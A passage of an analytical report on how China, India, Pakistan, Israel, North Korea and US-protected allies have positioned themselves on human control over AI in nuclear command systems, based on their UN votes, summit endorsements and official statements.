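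The promise still has some value because it rules out a system that would launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Such a system could tempt a state that plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, because that state must convince its enemies that it would still retaliate after a surprise attack on its capital. China's head of state publicly gave up that option, at least in words.

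China's reasons for accepting in November what it had declined in September are unclear. The November wording was narrower, only one other government was involved, and Xi could make the commitment in person as Biden's equal. Any of these differences may have been enough. The Seoul clause also repeated the three Western governments' pledge almost word for word, whereas China had a say in how the Lima sentence was worded.

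### The talks between Xi and Trump

Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and this time the two sides described the result differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details.

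Neither version mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's would cover them because using a nuclear weapon is a military decision. It could also cover some of the earlier steps that the Lima sentence omits. But a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a program's recommendation within seconds.

The Chinese version covers both civilian and military AI, and the word "always" allows no exceptions. However, it is about AI in general, while the Lima sentence specifies what a government may not hand over to a machine. A government could keep a promise to control AI and still let a program do almost anything in a nuclear command system, as long as somebody could switch it off.

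The Lima statement therefore remains the better evidence of what China accepts on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen talks mainly suggest that Beijing is still willing to discuss human control with Washington, even under an administration that rejects most international texts on AI. The two governments could work out the details in a bilateral dialogue on AI. According to Axios, the United States announced that dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, after an earlier summit in September 2026.

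### The abstention on resolution 80/23

China explained its vote on 31 October 2025, after the First Committee adopted the draft. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), the Chinese delegate said China supports "people-centered" military AI and has always kept its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable. The delegate also found "commendable elements" in the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risk.

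China objected that some paragraphs placed too much emphasis on the dangers of military AI. It also complained that the text touched on sensitive issues such as nuclear command without properly addressing the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states". It abstained on the draft as a whole and on both paragraphs that received separate votes.

RSIS considers this reasoning similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. The first objection resembles the American, British and French complaint that the draft neglected AI's benefits, and Russia had also called the subject extremely sensitive. But China did not make Russia's argument that a resolution was premature, and it did not ask anyone to vote against the draft.

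Mexico could have met the first objection by revising a few sentences, but it could do little about the second because nuclear command was the subject of the resolution. The Lima sentence does not require a state to discuss its command systems, whereas the Assembly demanded human control over those systems and asked governments to report voluntarily on how they ensure it. China's two positions are therefore consistent, though they do not cover most of the places where AI is likely to be used.

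China's other votes that day help show how seriously it took its objections to the Mexican draft. It voted against the resolution on the TPNW and against Japan's annual disarmament draft, so it was prepared to oppose nuclear texts it disliked. On a Brazilian and Norwegian proposal for a group of experts on verifying disarmament, it voted for the whole text and abstained on two paragraphs. It could have done the same with the Mexican draft. Instead, it withheld support from the whole text, which suggests that its doubts went beyond individual paragraphs, probably to the central demand about command systems.

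The three Western governments repeated their own pledge, but China's delegate did not repeat what Xi had agreed with Biden. China's assurance that its weapons are "controllable" does not replace that commitment, because a missile that launches only on a valid order is controllable even if a computer program determined that the order was needed.

### What China publishes about its own policy

The white paper appeared on 27 November 2025, four days before the full Assembly voted. China could easily have used it to write the Lima sentence into national policy, as the Assembly was about to urge nuclear-weapon states to do, but the chapters on nuclear weapons and military AI do not include the sentence.

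The nuclear chapter describes a highly centralised system in which units act in the "strictest and most accurate compliance" with orders from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. China adds that its rules and technical safeguards prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. This is an assurance that the armed forces will obey their leaders, but it does not cover how the leaders get their information or whether people carry out every step of an order.

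In the chapter on military AI, China says that human beings must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Nuclear weapons could count as relevant systems, but China does not mention them there. The chapter also refers to an earlier position paper on regulating military AI, in which China called on all countries, especially major ones, to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible" way.

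These documents support the description GZERO's experts gave in 2024. China has one principle for all weapons and another, agreed with the United States, for nuclear decisions, but it has not combined them in a national doctrine. Resolution 80/23 does not settle whether China has done enough, because the Assembly took note of the Lima affirmation but asked for published policies that also cover command systems.

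### No first use as the alternative

China's main proposal for reducing nuclear danger is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It has made that promise itself, "at any time and under any circumstances", and wants the other four nuclear-weapon states to make it to one another. It sent them a draft treaty in January 1994. In July 2024, four months before the Lima meeting, it repeated the proposal to the NPT parties and said a political statement would also be acceptable. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the First Committee that China's own policy would not change.

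China argues in the white paper that nuclear danger comes mostly from policies that allow first use. It says states should reduce risk by abandoning those policies, and it condemns as "hypocritical" those that create crises while calling for risk reduction. China has a point about human control, because a president who ordered a nuclear first strike after careful thought would satisfy every text on human control but would break a no-first-use pledge.

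China's no-first-use pledge restrains a government that knows it has not been attacked, while human control is meant to help one that wrongly believes it has been. How well the pledge protects against a false alarm depends on what China counts as an attack. If its commanders would wait for a nuclear explosion on Chinese soil, a faulty warning program could not easily cause a war. If they would fire while enemy missiles were still in the air, a false alarm could lead China to strike first while sincerely believing it was striking second. China says that it will strike "only after being attacked", which does not make clear whether it would wait for an explosion. Its investment in early warning and rapid response makes that question more important.

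China says its priority is no first use. Little evidence supports the inference that this explains its distance from human-control language. China did not mention no first use when it explained its vote on the Mexican draft. It also agreed to the Lima sentence without any American promise on first use, so it does not treat such a promise as a condition for accepting human-control language.

### Secrecy

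China openly defends its limited transparency. According to the United Nations, it explained its vote against Japan's draft by objecting to uniform standards of openness. It said states should decide for themselves what to disclose because their forces and security situations differ. A state with a smaller arsenal can reasonably fear that disclosure would help a stronger enemy find and destroy its weapons. The US delegate told the committee on 3 November that China "rapidly and opaquely" builds its nuclear forces, according to the United Nations transcript.

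China referred to this sensitivity in its explanation of vote, so secrecy is part of its stated reason for abstaining. But secrecy is a weak argument against much of what the Assembly asked for. China says in the white paper that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value at present, and it offers its no-first-use policy as the best example. A sentence stating who decides to use nuclear weapons and what AI may not do would be openness of that kind, and it would not reveal the number or location of missiles. The Assembly's request for information on how states carry out their policies is more intrusive, but it is voluntary and subject to national security.

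### UN bodies and texts led by others

China says the UN should play the central role in making rules for new military technologies, with a larger voice for developing countries. In the white paper, it rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by groups of countries. In October 2025, Ambassador Shen Jian warned of bloc confrontation in cyberspace and accused an unnamed country of using cybersecurity to suppress others (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*).

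Neither document names REAIM or the Political Declaration in these passages, so applying the complaint to them takes some inference. It fits the Political Declaration well, since Washington launched that text and gathered the signatures. It fits REAIM less well, because China endorsed the text from The Hague even though two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, had begun the summits.

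Perhaps China signed in 2023 because the UN offered no comparable discussion yet, and lost interest once it did. RSIS calls it misleading to blame the low number of endorsements at A Coruña on a rival UN process, because the same two governments also sponsored the UN's resolutions on military AI. That is a good answer for most states, but who sponsors a text may matter less to a government that cares which body adopts it. However, a preference for the UN does not easily explain China's refusal in Seoul, which came three months before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI. The nuclear clause or competition with the United States is a more likely explanation for that refusal.

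China's preference for the UN cannot explain its abstention on resolution 80/23, a UN text on which every member could vote. China declined to support even the paragraph that would let the Assembly return to the subject in 2026. But it neither opposed nor abstained on resolution 80/58, which set up UN talks on military AI in general, so its reluctance in the Assembly was about the nuclear subject.

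"The UN" can also mean bodies with different rules. In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference, and it works by consensus, so China could block a text there that it could not block in the General Assembly. This difference could explain why China supports the UN but is cool towards the Assembly's nuclear resolution, though Beijing has not given it as a reason.

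### The five-power dialogue and the NPT conference

China coordinated the regular dialogue among the five nuclear-weapon states from August 2024 to August 2025. The Lima agreement was reached during that year, and China could have proposed that all five adopt the same sentence, but the group issued no such statement. China also led the work on two editions of the group's glossary of nuclear terms. Defining "human control" in a third edition would address Russia's complaint that the phrase has no agreed meaning.

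No published account of the 2026 NPT Review Conference reports that China either defended the wording on human control or opposed it, as Russia did. China might have had grounds to object on principle, since it says in the white paper that the nuclear-weapon states differ so much that no measures to reduce nuclear risk "can be universally applied". But it also praises several measures that the five states took together, including a 2000 statement that they were not aiming their weapons at any state and the 2022 declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. China's proposal for mutual no first use would also apply to all five.

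At the conference, several states wanted to add a sentence on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The sentence was close to what Xi had told Biden and left out the early-warning and communications systems that China considers sensitive, so a Chinese delegate could have supported it without going much beyond existing policy. If China accepts that narrow wording in a later NPT text, its main objection has probably been to the scope of the broader versions. If it refuses, it more likely objects to making the promise to anyone besides the United States.

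## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

A sentence on human control in an NPT Review Conference document would cover China, which belongs to the treaty, but not India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside it and resist calls to join. On 31 October 2025, the day the First Committee voted on the nuclear AI draft, only these four states and Argentina voted against two paragraphs of an Egyptian draft on the Middle East, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Pakistan had objected to those paragraphs because they referred to universal membership of the NPT.

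Of the four settings, only the General Assembly has a recorded position from all four states. India and Pakistan abstained on resolution 80/23, while Israel and North Korea voted against it. In explaining their votes, India and Pakistan both accepted that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea did not explain their votes.

### India's sentence on human decisions

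India spoke on 3 November, three days after the committee adopted the draft. India (2025) said that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". It also acknowledged that military AI poses ethical, legal and security concerns, and that the use of AI in NC3 "raises questions".

India's sentence, like the one Xi and Biden agreed on, covers only the decision and not the information behind it. India also left out "control" and "oversight", which the Assembly used without defining. India's "would" is weaker than the "will" of the 2022 pledge, though this may read too much into a short statement written for one vote.

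The sentence is still useful because India has few other occasions to make such a statement. India submits no national reports to NPT conferences and takes no part in the dialogue among the five nuclear-weapon states. It chose to state a position even though it could have argued that the Assembly's request to publish policies on human control was meant only for those five states.

### Why India abstained

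India called AI in NC3 a very complex subject that requires further deliberation. The resolution offered more deliberation, putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 and stressing the need for common understandings. India had also said that the work programme of a proposed expert group on verifying disarmament needed "further deliberation". It called for separate votes on four paragraphs of that draft, then voted for the draft as a whole. On the AI draft, India requested no separate votes and withheld its support from the entire text, so complexity alone probably does not explain its position.

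India's next reason for abstaining was that states lack a common understanding of some of the concepts. It did not specify which ones, but it probably meant human control and oversight. Russia had made much the same argument, but it called the draft premature and urged others to vote against it. Abstaining fits the argument better than voting against, since a government that finds a demand unclear has no strong reason to reject it.

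India also believes that AI "could potentially have positive effects in enhancing NC3". This is more specific than the joint complaint by the United States, Britain and France, who did not specify where the benefits would arise. The resolution omits benefits to nuclear command, but India gave no example of one. One might be a program that helps analysts recognise a false alarm, which would be valuable between neighbours whose missiles could arrive within minutes. The resolution would not prevent India from installing such a program under human control.

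### The fear of stigma

India's last reason was that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized". To stigmatise a technology is to make people judge any use of it as wrong before looking at what it does.

Supporters of the TPNW hope to make nuclear weapons illegitimate. Cuba told the committee on 30 October that the treaty "delegitimizes" their existence, according to the United Nations transcript. All six original sponsors of the AI draft are parties to the treaty. India did not say so, but it may have worried that these states would try to make military AI illegitimate too, starting with its most frightening use.

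The preamble's paragraph on the technical limits of AI gives some support to the worry, and Switzerland also thought that paragraph might overstate the risk. A defence ministry that wants to buy a well-tested program for sorting radar data might find it harder to justify the purchase at home if the UN has described such programs only as a danger.

India's claim that the resolution stigmatises AI "as a whole" is overstated, however. The resolution covers AI in one kind of military system, and it encourages governments to explore how AI could help verify disarmament. Unless India also objected to the central demand, it could have abstained on the one paragraph and voted for the resolution, as Switzerland did.

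### India and the texts written outside the UN

India attended the 2024 Seoul summit but declined to endorse the outcome. It is also not on the lists of governments that endorsed the A Coruña text and the Political Declaration. It does not appear to have publicly explained any of these decisions, so its reasons have to be inferred from its conduct elsewhere.

Concerns about nuclear language may explain India's decision on the Seoul text, which copied the 2022 pledge and therefore covers more than India has ever promised. They cannot explain its decisions on the A Coruña text and the Political Declaration, which contain no nuclear clause.

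India does take part in some international discussion of military AI. The UN record does not list it among the states that opposed or abstained on resolution 80/58. According to Reaching Critical Will, India explained its vote on the draft in committee, so it was probably present and voted in favour. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that resolution and also started the REAIM summits, so India has no general objection to texts from those two governments.

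The forum may explain the difference. When India explained its doubts about the expert group on verification, it said the group should work under the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and it praised the Conference's mandate, membership and rules of procedure. It also wanted the experts to represent governments and decide by consensus. Neither the REAIM summits nor the Political Declaration has such rules.

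India is also wary of commitments that can't be verified. In its November statement it objected to moratoria on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, because they are "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", and it prefers a treaty. That description also fits every REAIM text and the Political Declaration. But India relies on voluntary restraint when it suits its own policy. In the same statement it reaffirmed its unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, which is just as reversible.

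These positions suggest that India will announce limits on itself in its own words but is reluctant to sign up to a list that others wrote. Its sentence on human decisions fits this pattern, since India made the statement alone and abstained on the common text in the same speech. It takes the same view of the NPT. Before the votes, India (2025) argued that calls for states outside the treaty to join it conflict with the principle that states accept treaties by free consent.

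### Pakistan's abstention

Pakistan explained its votes after the committee acted on the nuclear drafts. It agreed that integrating AI with nuclear weapons creates strategic risks, particularly in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and said that decisions to use the weapons "should only be taken by humans", according to the United Nations transcript.

Pakistan abstained on the draft as a whole but voted for both paragraphs that received separate votes. One lists AI's technical weaknesses, and the other put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. China abstained on both. Among the nuclear-armed states that explained their votes, only Pakistan reported supporting any part of the text. Its vote for the agenda paragraph is good evidence that it wanted the discussion to continue.

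Pakistan objected mainly that the draft left out too much. It argued that the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons "are not limited to NC3 systems alone", and that decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems could also cause a conflict to escalate in regions with nuclear weapons.

A hypothetical crisis shows why this is a strong point. One state's AI surveillance program reports that it has located most of a neighbour's mobile missile launchers. The state's commanders become more confident that they could destroy the launchers, and they send autonomous drones to attack nearby radars. The neighbour's leaders cannot tell whether this is a limited raid or the beginning of an attack on their nuclear forces. After discussing it, they decide to use a nuclear weapon before they lose it. AI has helped to start a nuclear war, even though both states complied with resolution 80/23 by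 keeping people in control of every part of their nuclear command systems.

Pakistan's second objection was that the draft overlooked nuclear-armed states' different practices for publishing or sharing sensitive information about their command systems. A state with a small arsenal has good reason to worry, because details of how orders reach its missiles could help a stronger enemy stop them. But the Assembly's request for information was voluntary, so each state could keep to its own practice. Pakistan, like India, could also have argued that the request was meant only for the five nuclear-weapon states. By objecting, Pakistan seems to have assumed that the request might apply to it as well.

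The omissions Pakistan complained of were a better reason to ask for a further resolution than to withhold support from this one. Pakistan had larger doubts about the verification draft, since it thinks such work makes little sense without a treaty to verify. It still voted for that text "in principle" and abstained on two paragraphs.

### What Pakistan has proposed at the UN

Pakistan set out its views at length in a submission under resolution 79/239, the 2024 resolution that asked governments for their views on military AI. It argues that nuclear deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political judgment, and that AI could remove or weaken all of them. It notes that some states have committed to meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan supports this principle and "urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" it. Pakistan abstained a few months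 later when the UN General Assembly voted to make a similar request.

In the submission, Pakistan explains why it is so concerned about systems outside nuclear command. It warns that AI used for surveillance and data analysis could give a state "a false sense of confidence" that it can destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. It adds that automated responses in a crisis could make it hard to limit how far and how long a conflict runs. Pakistan does not name India in these passages, but it refers repeatedly to regions with tense nuclear relations.

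Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif was more direct at the Security Council on 24 September 2025 (also covered in Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025). Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports that Asif, referring to the four-day conflict with India that May, said one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous munitions and high-speed dual-capable cruise missiles" against another. A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the side under attack may not know which until it lands. Asif's speech gives Pakistan's account of the fighting and does not show that AI affected any nuclear decision, but it helps explain why Pakistan's government would find a text limited to NC3 incomplete.

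Pakistan wants several UN bodies to share the work:

| Body | What Pakistan proposes |
|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | A new agenda item, first proposed in 2023, and negotiations on AI and nuclear risk |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Guidelines on confidence-building measures for military AI, both global and regional |
| First Committee | Regular reports and a catalogue of military AI capabilities, based on information that states volunteer |
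| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | A binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control |

Pakistan lists three possible measures for the Conference on Disarmament. States would commit to keeping human control and not replacing human judgment in decisions to use nuclear weapons. They would not use AI to manipulate data or to target one another's nuclear command, control and communications systems. They would also limit AI capabilities that could set off pre-emptive strikes.

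In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly asked each state to keep control of its own systems. Pakistan also wants a ban on targeting opponents' nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which the resolution does not include. Even careful staff may pass on a false warning if an enemy has altered their data. The ban would be hard to enforce, because a state could break into a command system and leave little evidence of who did it.

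Pakistan's choice of forum, the Conference on Disarmament, is less promising. Pakistan praises the Conference because its consensus rule protects every member's vital interests. But the same rule can hold up a negotiation, and Pakistan has long opposed talks there on a treaty that would ban only future production of fissile material. In October 2025 it called such a treaty a "non-starter" because it would leave existing stocks in place. India would have to agree before the Conference could begin to negotiate on AI.

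Pakistan's complaint about disclosure is also in tension with its suggestion that the UN might eventually create a register of military applications of AI. A register could reveal more than a short policy statement on human control, although Pakistan's suggestion does not specifically cover nuclear command.

### Restraint in South Asia

Pakistan has long proposed a Strategic Restraint Regime for South Asia, which would combine limits on nuclear weapons and missiles, a balance of conventional forces and the settlement of disputes. India has not accepted it. In its general-debate statement, Pakistan also called for renewed regional control of conventional arms and for rules on new military technologies.

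Some of these ideas reached the First Committee in autumn 2025, when it adopted four Pakistani drafts, including measures on regional disarmament and confidence-building. None of the four is specifically about AI. Arab News' *UN disarmament panel passes Pakistan-led resolutions on arms control, nuclear security* (2025) notes that the adoption followed the May conflict, in which around 70 people died.

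India and Pakistan have little faith in each other's initiatives. India sponsors a yearly resolution called "Reducing nuclear danger". Pakistan abstained on it in 2025, arguing that India was itself increasing the danger by expanding its arsenal and raising the readiness of its nuclear forces. This distrust makes it harder for either country to lead a regional discussion on AI and nuclear weapons, though it does not explain their abstentions on the AI draft, which came from Mexico.

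### Whether one text could satisfy both

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | "Would be taken by humans" | "Should only be taken by humans" |
| Main objection to resolution 80/23 | It judges AI too early and too harshly | It leaves out AI risks beyond NC3 |
| AI in NC3 | Could have positive effects | Creates strategic risks |
| Disclosure of NC3 practices | Not raised | Differs from state to state |
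| A Coruña text | Not endorsed | Endorsed |

Neither India nor Pakistan disputes the principle of human control, but they would want opposite changes to the resolution. India would probably want fewer warnings and some recognition that AI might improve nuclear command, while Pakistan would want more warnings, including about surveillance, drones and decision support in conventional war. Adding those subjects to satisfy Pakistan would leave India with more military technologies to defend.

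Their different choices on the A Coruña text follow from this. The endorsers agreed that AI should support human judgment in decision-making, not replace it, and they suggested crisis communication arrangements. Both points address Pakistan's worries about conventional systems. The text also contains no commitments on nuclear command, so Pakistan could endorse it without reopening the question of disclosure. In its UN submission, Pakistan sees value in initiatives outside the UN as long as they complement UN work and do not replace it. This could explain the endorsement, but it makes Pakistan's absence from the Political Declaration harder to explain, and Pakistan does not appear to have given a reason for that absence.

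India and Pakistan might both sign a much shorter text, a single sentence stating that only people will decide to use nuclear weapons, since both have already said nearly that. This text would leave out early warning and AI in conventional forces, so it would do little about the crisis that Pakistan fears most. The two states could also make the promise to each other without involving the UN. Despite their poor relations, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since the 1990s, under an agreement not to attack those sites.

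### Israel

Israel voted against resolution 80/23 and did not explain why. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate explained Israel's votes on two other drafts on 3 November, one on fissile material and one on nuclear tests, but did not mention the AI draft. Reaching Critical Will lists no Israeli explanation of the vote against resolution 80/58 either. Israel attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its text, and it has not endorsed the A Coruña text or the Political Declaration. It does not appear to have made any public statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

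Secrecy is the most likely reason Israel has not made such a statement. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a government cannot easily explain who controls weapons it does not admit to having. Secrecy explains Israel's silence better than its vote, because Israel could have abstained or stayed away without revealing anything.

Israel may also have followed the United States in its votes on military AI, though it has not confirmed this. Neither country opposed the 2024 resolution, and both voted against its successor in 2025. They also voted together against drafts on the Middle East and on weapons in space that nearly every other state supported. But Israel supported the 2025 resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty, which the United States opposed.

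### North Korea

North Korea voted against all three resolutions (79/239, 80/58 and 80/23) and has endorsed neither the A Coruña text nor the Political Declaration. It did not explain its vote on the nuclear AI draft. Its delegate spoke on 30 October 2025, but about three other drafts containing paragraphs that criticised North Korea's nuclear programme.

That speech suggests a possible motive. The delegate said that North Korea's right to nuclear weapons should not be "put on the table of discussion by any resolutions in this Committee". Requiring human control would limit how a state operates its nuclear weapons without questioning its right to have them. North Korea voted for both Egyptian drafts on the Middle East as a whole, so it does not oppose every nuclear text. It seems to object mainly to those that could apply to itself.

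Resolution 80/23 would apply to North Korea more clearly than to India or Pakistan, at least by North Korea's own account. Its delegate told the committee that the constitution makes the country a "nuclear weapon State" and that this status is irreversible. The NPT's parties reject that claim, but North Korea cannot easily make it and also say that a request to nuclear-weapon states does not apply to North Korea.

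North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives the country's leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, but it could also mean that equipment would launch the weapons without them. The law is unclear on this point, and North Korea has made no public promise that would rule out a launch without human involvement.

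## Allies under American nuclear protection

The United States promises to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia with nuclear weapons if necessary, an arrangement known as extended deterrence. When the First Committee voted on the Mexican draft on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, according to the United Nations roll call. These allies accounted for 31 of the 44 abstentions. Australia voted for the draft.

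Many of the 31 had endorsed human control of nuclear weapons at the Seoul summit a year earlier, and South Korea had hosted the summit. Most NATO members abstained, probably out of solidarity with the nuclear powers that protect them. Japan's votes fit better with its stated objection to the wording than with solidarity.

The allies' votes in October 2025 are less inconsistent with the summit texts than they appear. Of the texts these allies endorsed, only the Seoul one has a clause on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France also endorsed it, so an ally could accept it without disagreeing with any of the three. All three opposed the human-control language in the October vote.

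### Japan's reasons and the silence of the others

Japan was the only one of the 31 to explain its vote. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Norway or any other NATO member without nuclear weapons. South Korea spoke on 3 November, but only to criticise a broader disarmament draft by the New Agenda Coalition. It complained that one paragraph in effect created "a third category" of NPT parties, apparently meaning states that rely on another country's nuclear weapons.

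Japan's delegate at the same meeting recognised the importance of the subject and praised Mexico for engaging with states that held different views, according to the United Nations transcript. Japan had abstained "considering the risks and opportunities associated with AI" and the need to balance them. It wanted to continue the discussion with Mexico and others, using "a realistic and pragmatic approach to nuclear disarmament".

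Japan's delegate did not name any opportunity that the draft had overlooked, or object to the demand for human control, its scope or the request that governments publish their policies. But Japan's votes on separate paragraphs match its statement. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical limits and voted for the one that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

In the same speech, Japan explained its vote against the TPNW resolution by arguing that changing the reality of nuclear weapons requires engagement with the states that have them. Japan did not apply this argument to the AI draft, but the same reasoning may have influenced its abstention, since none of the nuclear-armed states supported that draft either. Japan's complaint about balance also resembles the one in the joint American, British and French statement of 31 October. The four governments may have agreed on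 this point, or Japan may have chosen a reason the United States had already given.

South Korea went further than Japan on the paragraph about AI's technical limits, voting against it along with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, Argentina and Burundi. The roll call contains no later correction by South Korea, which suggests that the objection was real. Without an explanation from the government, it is unclear whether South Korea thought the risks were exaggerated, as Switzerland did, or had another concern.

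### Why Australia's vote matters

Australia, like Japan, relies on American nuclear protection. It made much the same complaint as Japan but voted for the whole draft and for both paragraphs that were voted on separately. According to the United Nations transcript of 30 October, Australia told the committee that AI is "neither inherently positive or negative" and that the text would have benefited from more about AI's opportunities.

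Australia decided that other parts of the text mattered more. It said the draft sent "an important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and showed that other countries still expected openness about nuclear policies. It also cited its foreign minister's recent speech to the Security Council, which said that human judgment and conscience should constrain any such decision. Australia's description was narrower than the draft itself, because the Assembly's demand covers whole command systems as well as the decision.

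Switzerland, which has no nuclear protector, criticised the draft on more points than Japan did. It said the draft neglected the particular difficulties of ensuring human control in the nuclear field and was too vague about follow-up work. It still voted in favour, so the wording alone does not explain why 31 allies withheld their support.

### Whether the allies followed Washington

These allies do not simply copy American votes. The United States voted against the general draft on military AI, which became resolution 80/58. The Netherlands and South Korea led that draft, and all the other NATO members without nuclear weapons co-sponsored it, along with Japan and Australia.

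That comparison rules out the idea that the allies automatically follow the United States, but it does not fully explain their votes. The general draft made no demand about nuclear weapons, and Britain and France co-sponsored it. Other First Committee votes in the same session help separate the effects of these two differences.

| Draft (2025) | United States | Britain and France | 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
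|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | Against | For | All for | For | For | For |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Against | For | All for | For | For | For |
| Meeting on help for victims of nuclear use and testing | Abstained | Against | All for | For | For | For |
| AI in NC3 | Against | Against | All abstained | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| New Agenda Coalition's disarmament draft | Against | Against | All against | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
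| Myanmar's disarmament draft | Against | Against | All against | Abstained | Against | Against |

The test ban vote shows that allies will oppose Washington on a nuclear subject. They also supported the draft about victims, which none of the three Western nuclear powers backed. But neither draft dealt with how those powers operate the weapons that protect the allies today. The two broad disarmament drafts came closer to that subject, and the NATO members voted against both.

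The allies voted with the three against the disarmament drafts but abstained on the AI draft, which also concerned the operation of nuclear forces. Their abstention seems to reflect a shared wish to protect nuclear deterrence and some sympathy for Mexico's request, more than obedience to Washington.

Governments know that others may read their votes as signals about an alliance. On 3 November the American delegate explained the US abstention on Japan's annual disarmament draft and added that the vote "in no way reflects on our steadfast commitment to our Japanese allies". The delegate gave Australia the same assurance about the test ban draft it had presented. If the United States feels a need to reassure its allies, an ally that relies on American protection may worry even more about how its own vote will look.

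The vote within the European Union also suggests that NATO membership influenced states' positions. The four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) all voted for the AI draft. Of the 23 in NATO, 22 abstained and France voted against. Austria, Ireland and Malta belong to the TPNW, so their support may reflect their general view of nuclear weapons. Cyprus has not joined that treaty and, like Switzerland, abstained on the paragraph about technical limits before voting for the whole text.

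Twenty-nine NATO governments abstained, which suggests they consulted one another, although no published statement confirms it. If each had judged the wording separately, at least one would probably have reached the same conclusion as Cyprus, Switzerland or Australia. Mongolia, Serbia and Fiji also abstained, so nuclear protection was not the only possible reason to do so.

### The vote on returning to the subject

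The vote on paragraph 4 is a better test of the two explanations than the vote on the whole draft. The paragraph only placed the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. A government that wanted a more balanced text had good reason to support the paragraph, because another session would offer a chance to improve the wording.

Japan, Belgium and Canada voted for this paragraph, although the United States, Britain and France voted against it. These three allies were therefore willing to disagree openly with their protectors about continuing the discussion. Belgium is widely believed to host American nuclear bombs, and Canada runs the North American missile-warning command jointly with the United States, so a close role in nuclear defence did not prevent a vote in favour. (Pakistan's delegate said that it had supported the paragraph too, but the roll call records an abstention.)

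The other 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons and South Korea abstained. Objections to how the draft balanced AI's risks and benefits do not easily explain that choice. These states did not give their reasons, but they may have doubted that the Assembly was a useful place to discuss nuclear command, or they may have wanted to avoid disagreeing directly with the three nuclear powers.

### What the same states asked for in the NPT

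Five months later, several of these allies set out a common position in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). Of the group's twelve members, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Türkiye had abstained on the AI draft, while Australia, Chile, Mexico, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates had voted for it. The roll call lists the twelfth, Nigeria, in favour of the two paragraphs voted on separately, but not in the vote on the whole draft.

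Their working paper mentions neither AI nor human control. The closest item, in a list of eleven ways to reduce nuclear risk, is "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The group welcomed the UN resolution that set up a group of experts on verifying disarmament, but did not mention resolution 80/23, which the Assembly had adopted on the same day. Mexico and the six abstaining allies may have been unable to agree on it. The group also based most of the paper on its earlier ones, which may partly explain the omission.

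The group's actual requests are more relevant to the abstentions. It asked nuclear-weapon states to publish their doctrines and report the number, type and status of their warheads, which is more intrusive than anything the Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23. It also called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and said that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. Both points also appear in the preamble of resolution 80/23.

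The resolution's disarmament language and requests for openness are therefore probably not why the six allies abstained. The allies more likely objected to its account of AI's risks and the breadth of its demand. They may also have abstained because the three Western nuclear powers opposed it.

South Korea is not in this group, but it backed some version of human-control language at the Review Conference, according to Sethi and Samudra. The draft wording was much shorter than resolution 80/23 and omitted the list of ways AI might fail, which South Korea had opposed in October. This supports the view that South Korea accepted the principle and disliked the Mexican text. However, the United States, Britain and France did not publicly oppose the NPT wording, so South Korea could support it without visibly disagreeing with Washington.

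A revised General Assembly draft could show whether allies abstain because they find the text unbalanced or because of their protector's views. If Mexico dropped the passage on technical limits and added that AI might help prevent false alarms, allies concerned about balance would have little reason to abstain, even if the nuclear powers still voted against the draft. Voting for it may have become harder for some European governments. Sethi and Samudra note that shortly before the conference, France announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners, which now have another protector's views to consider.

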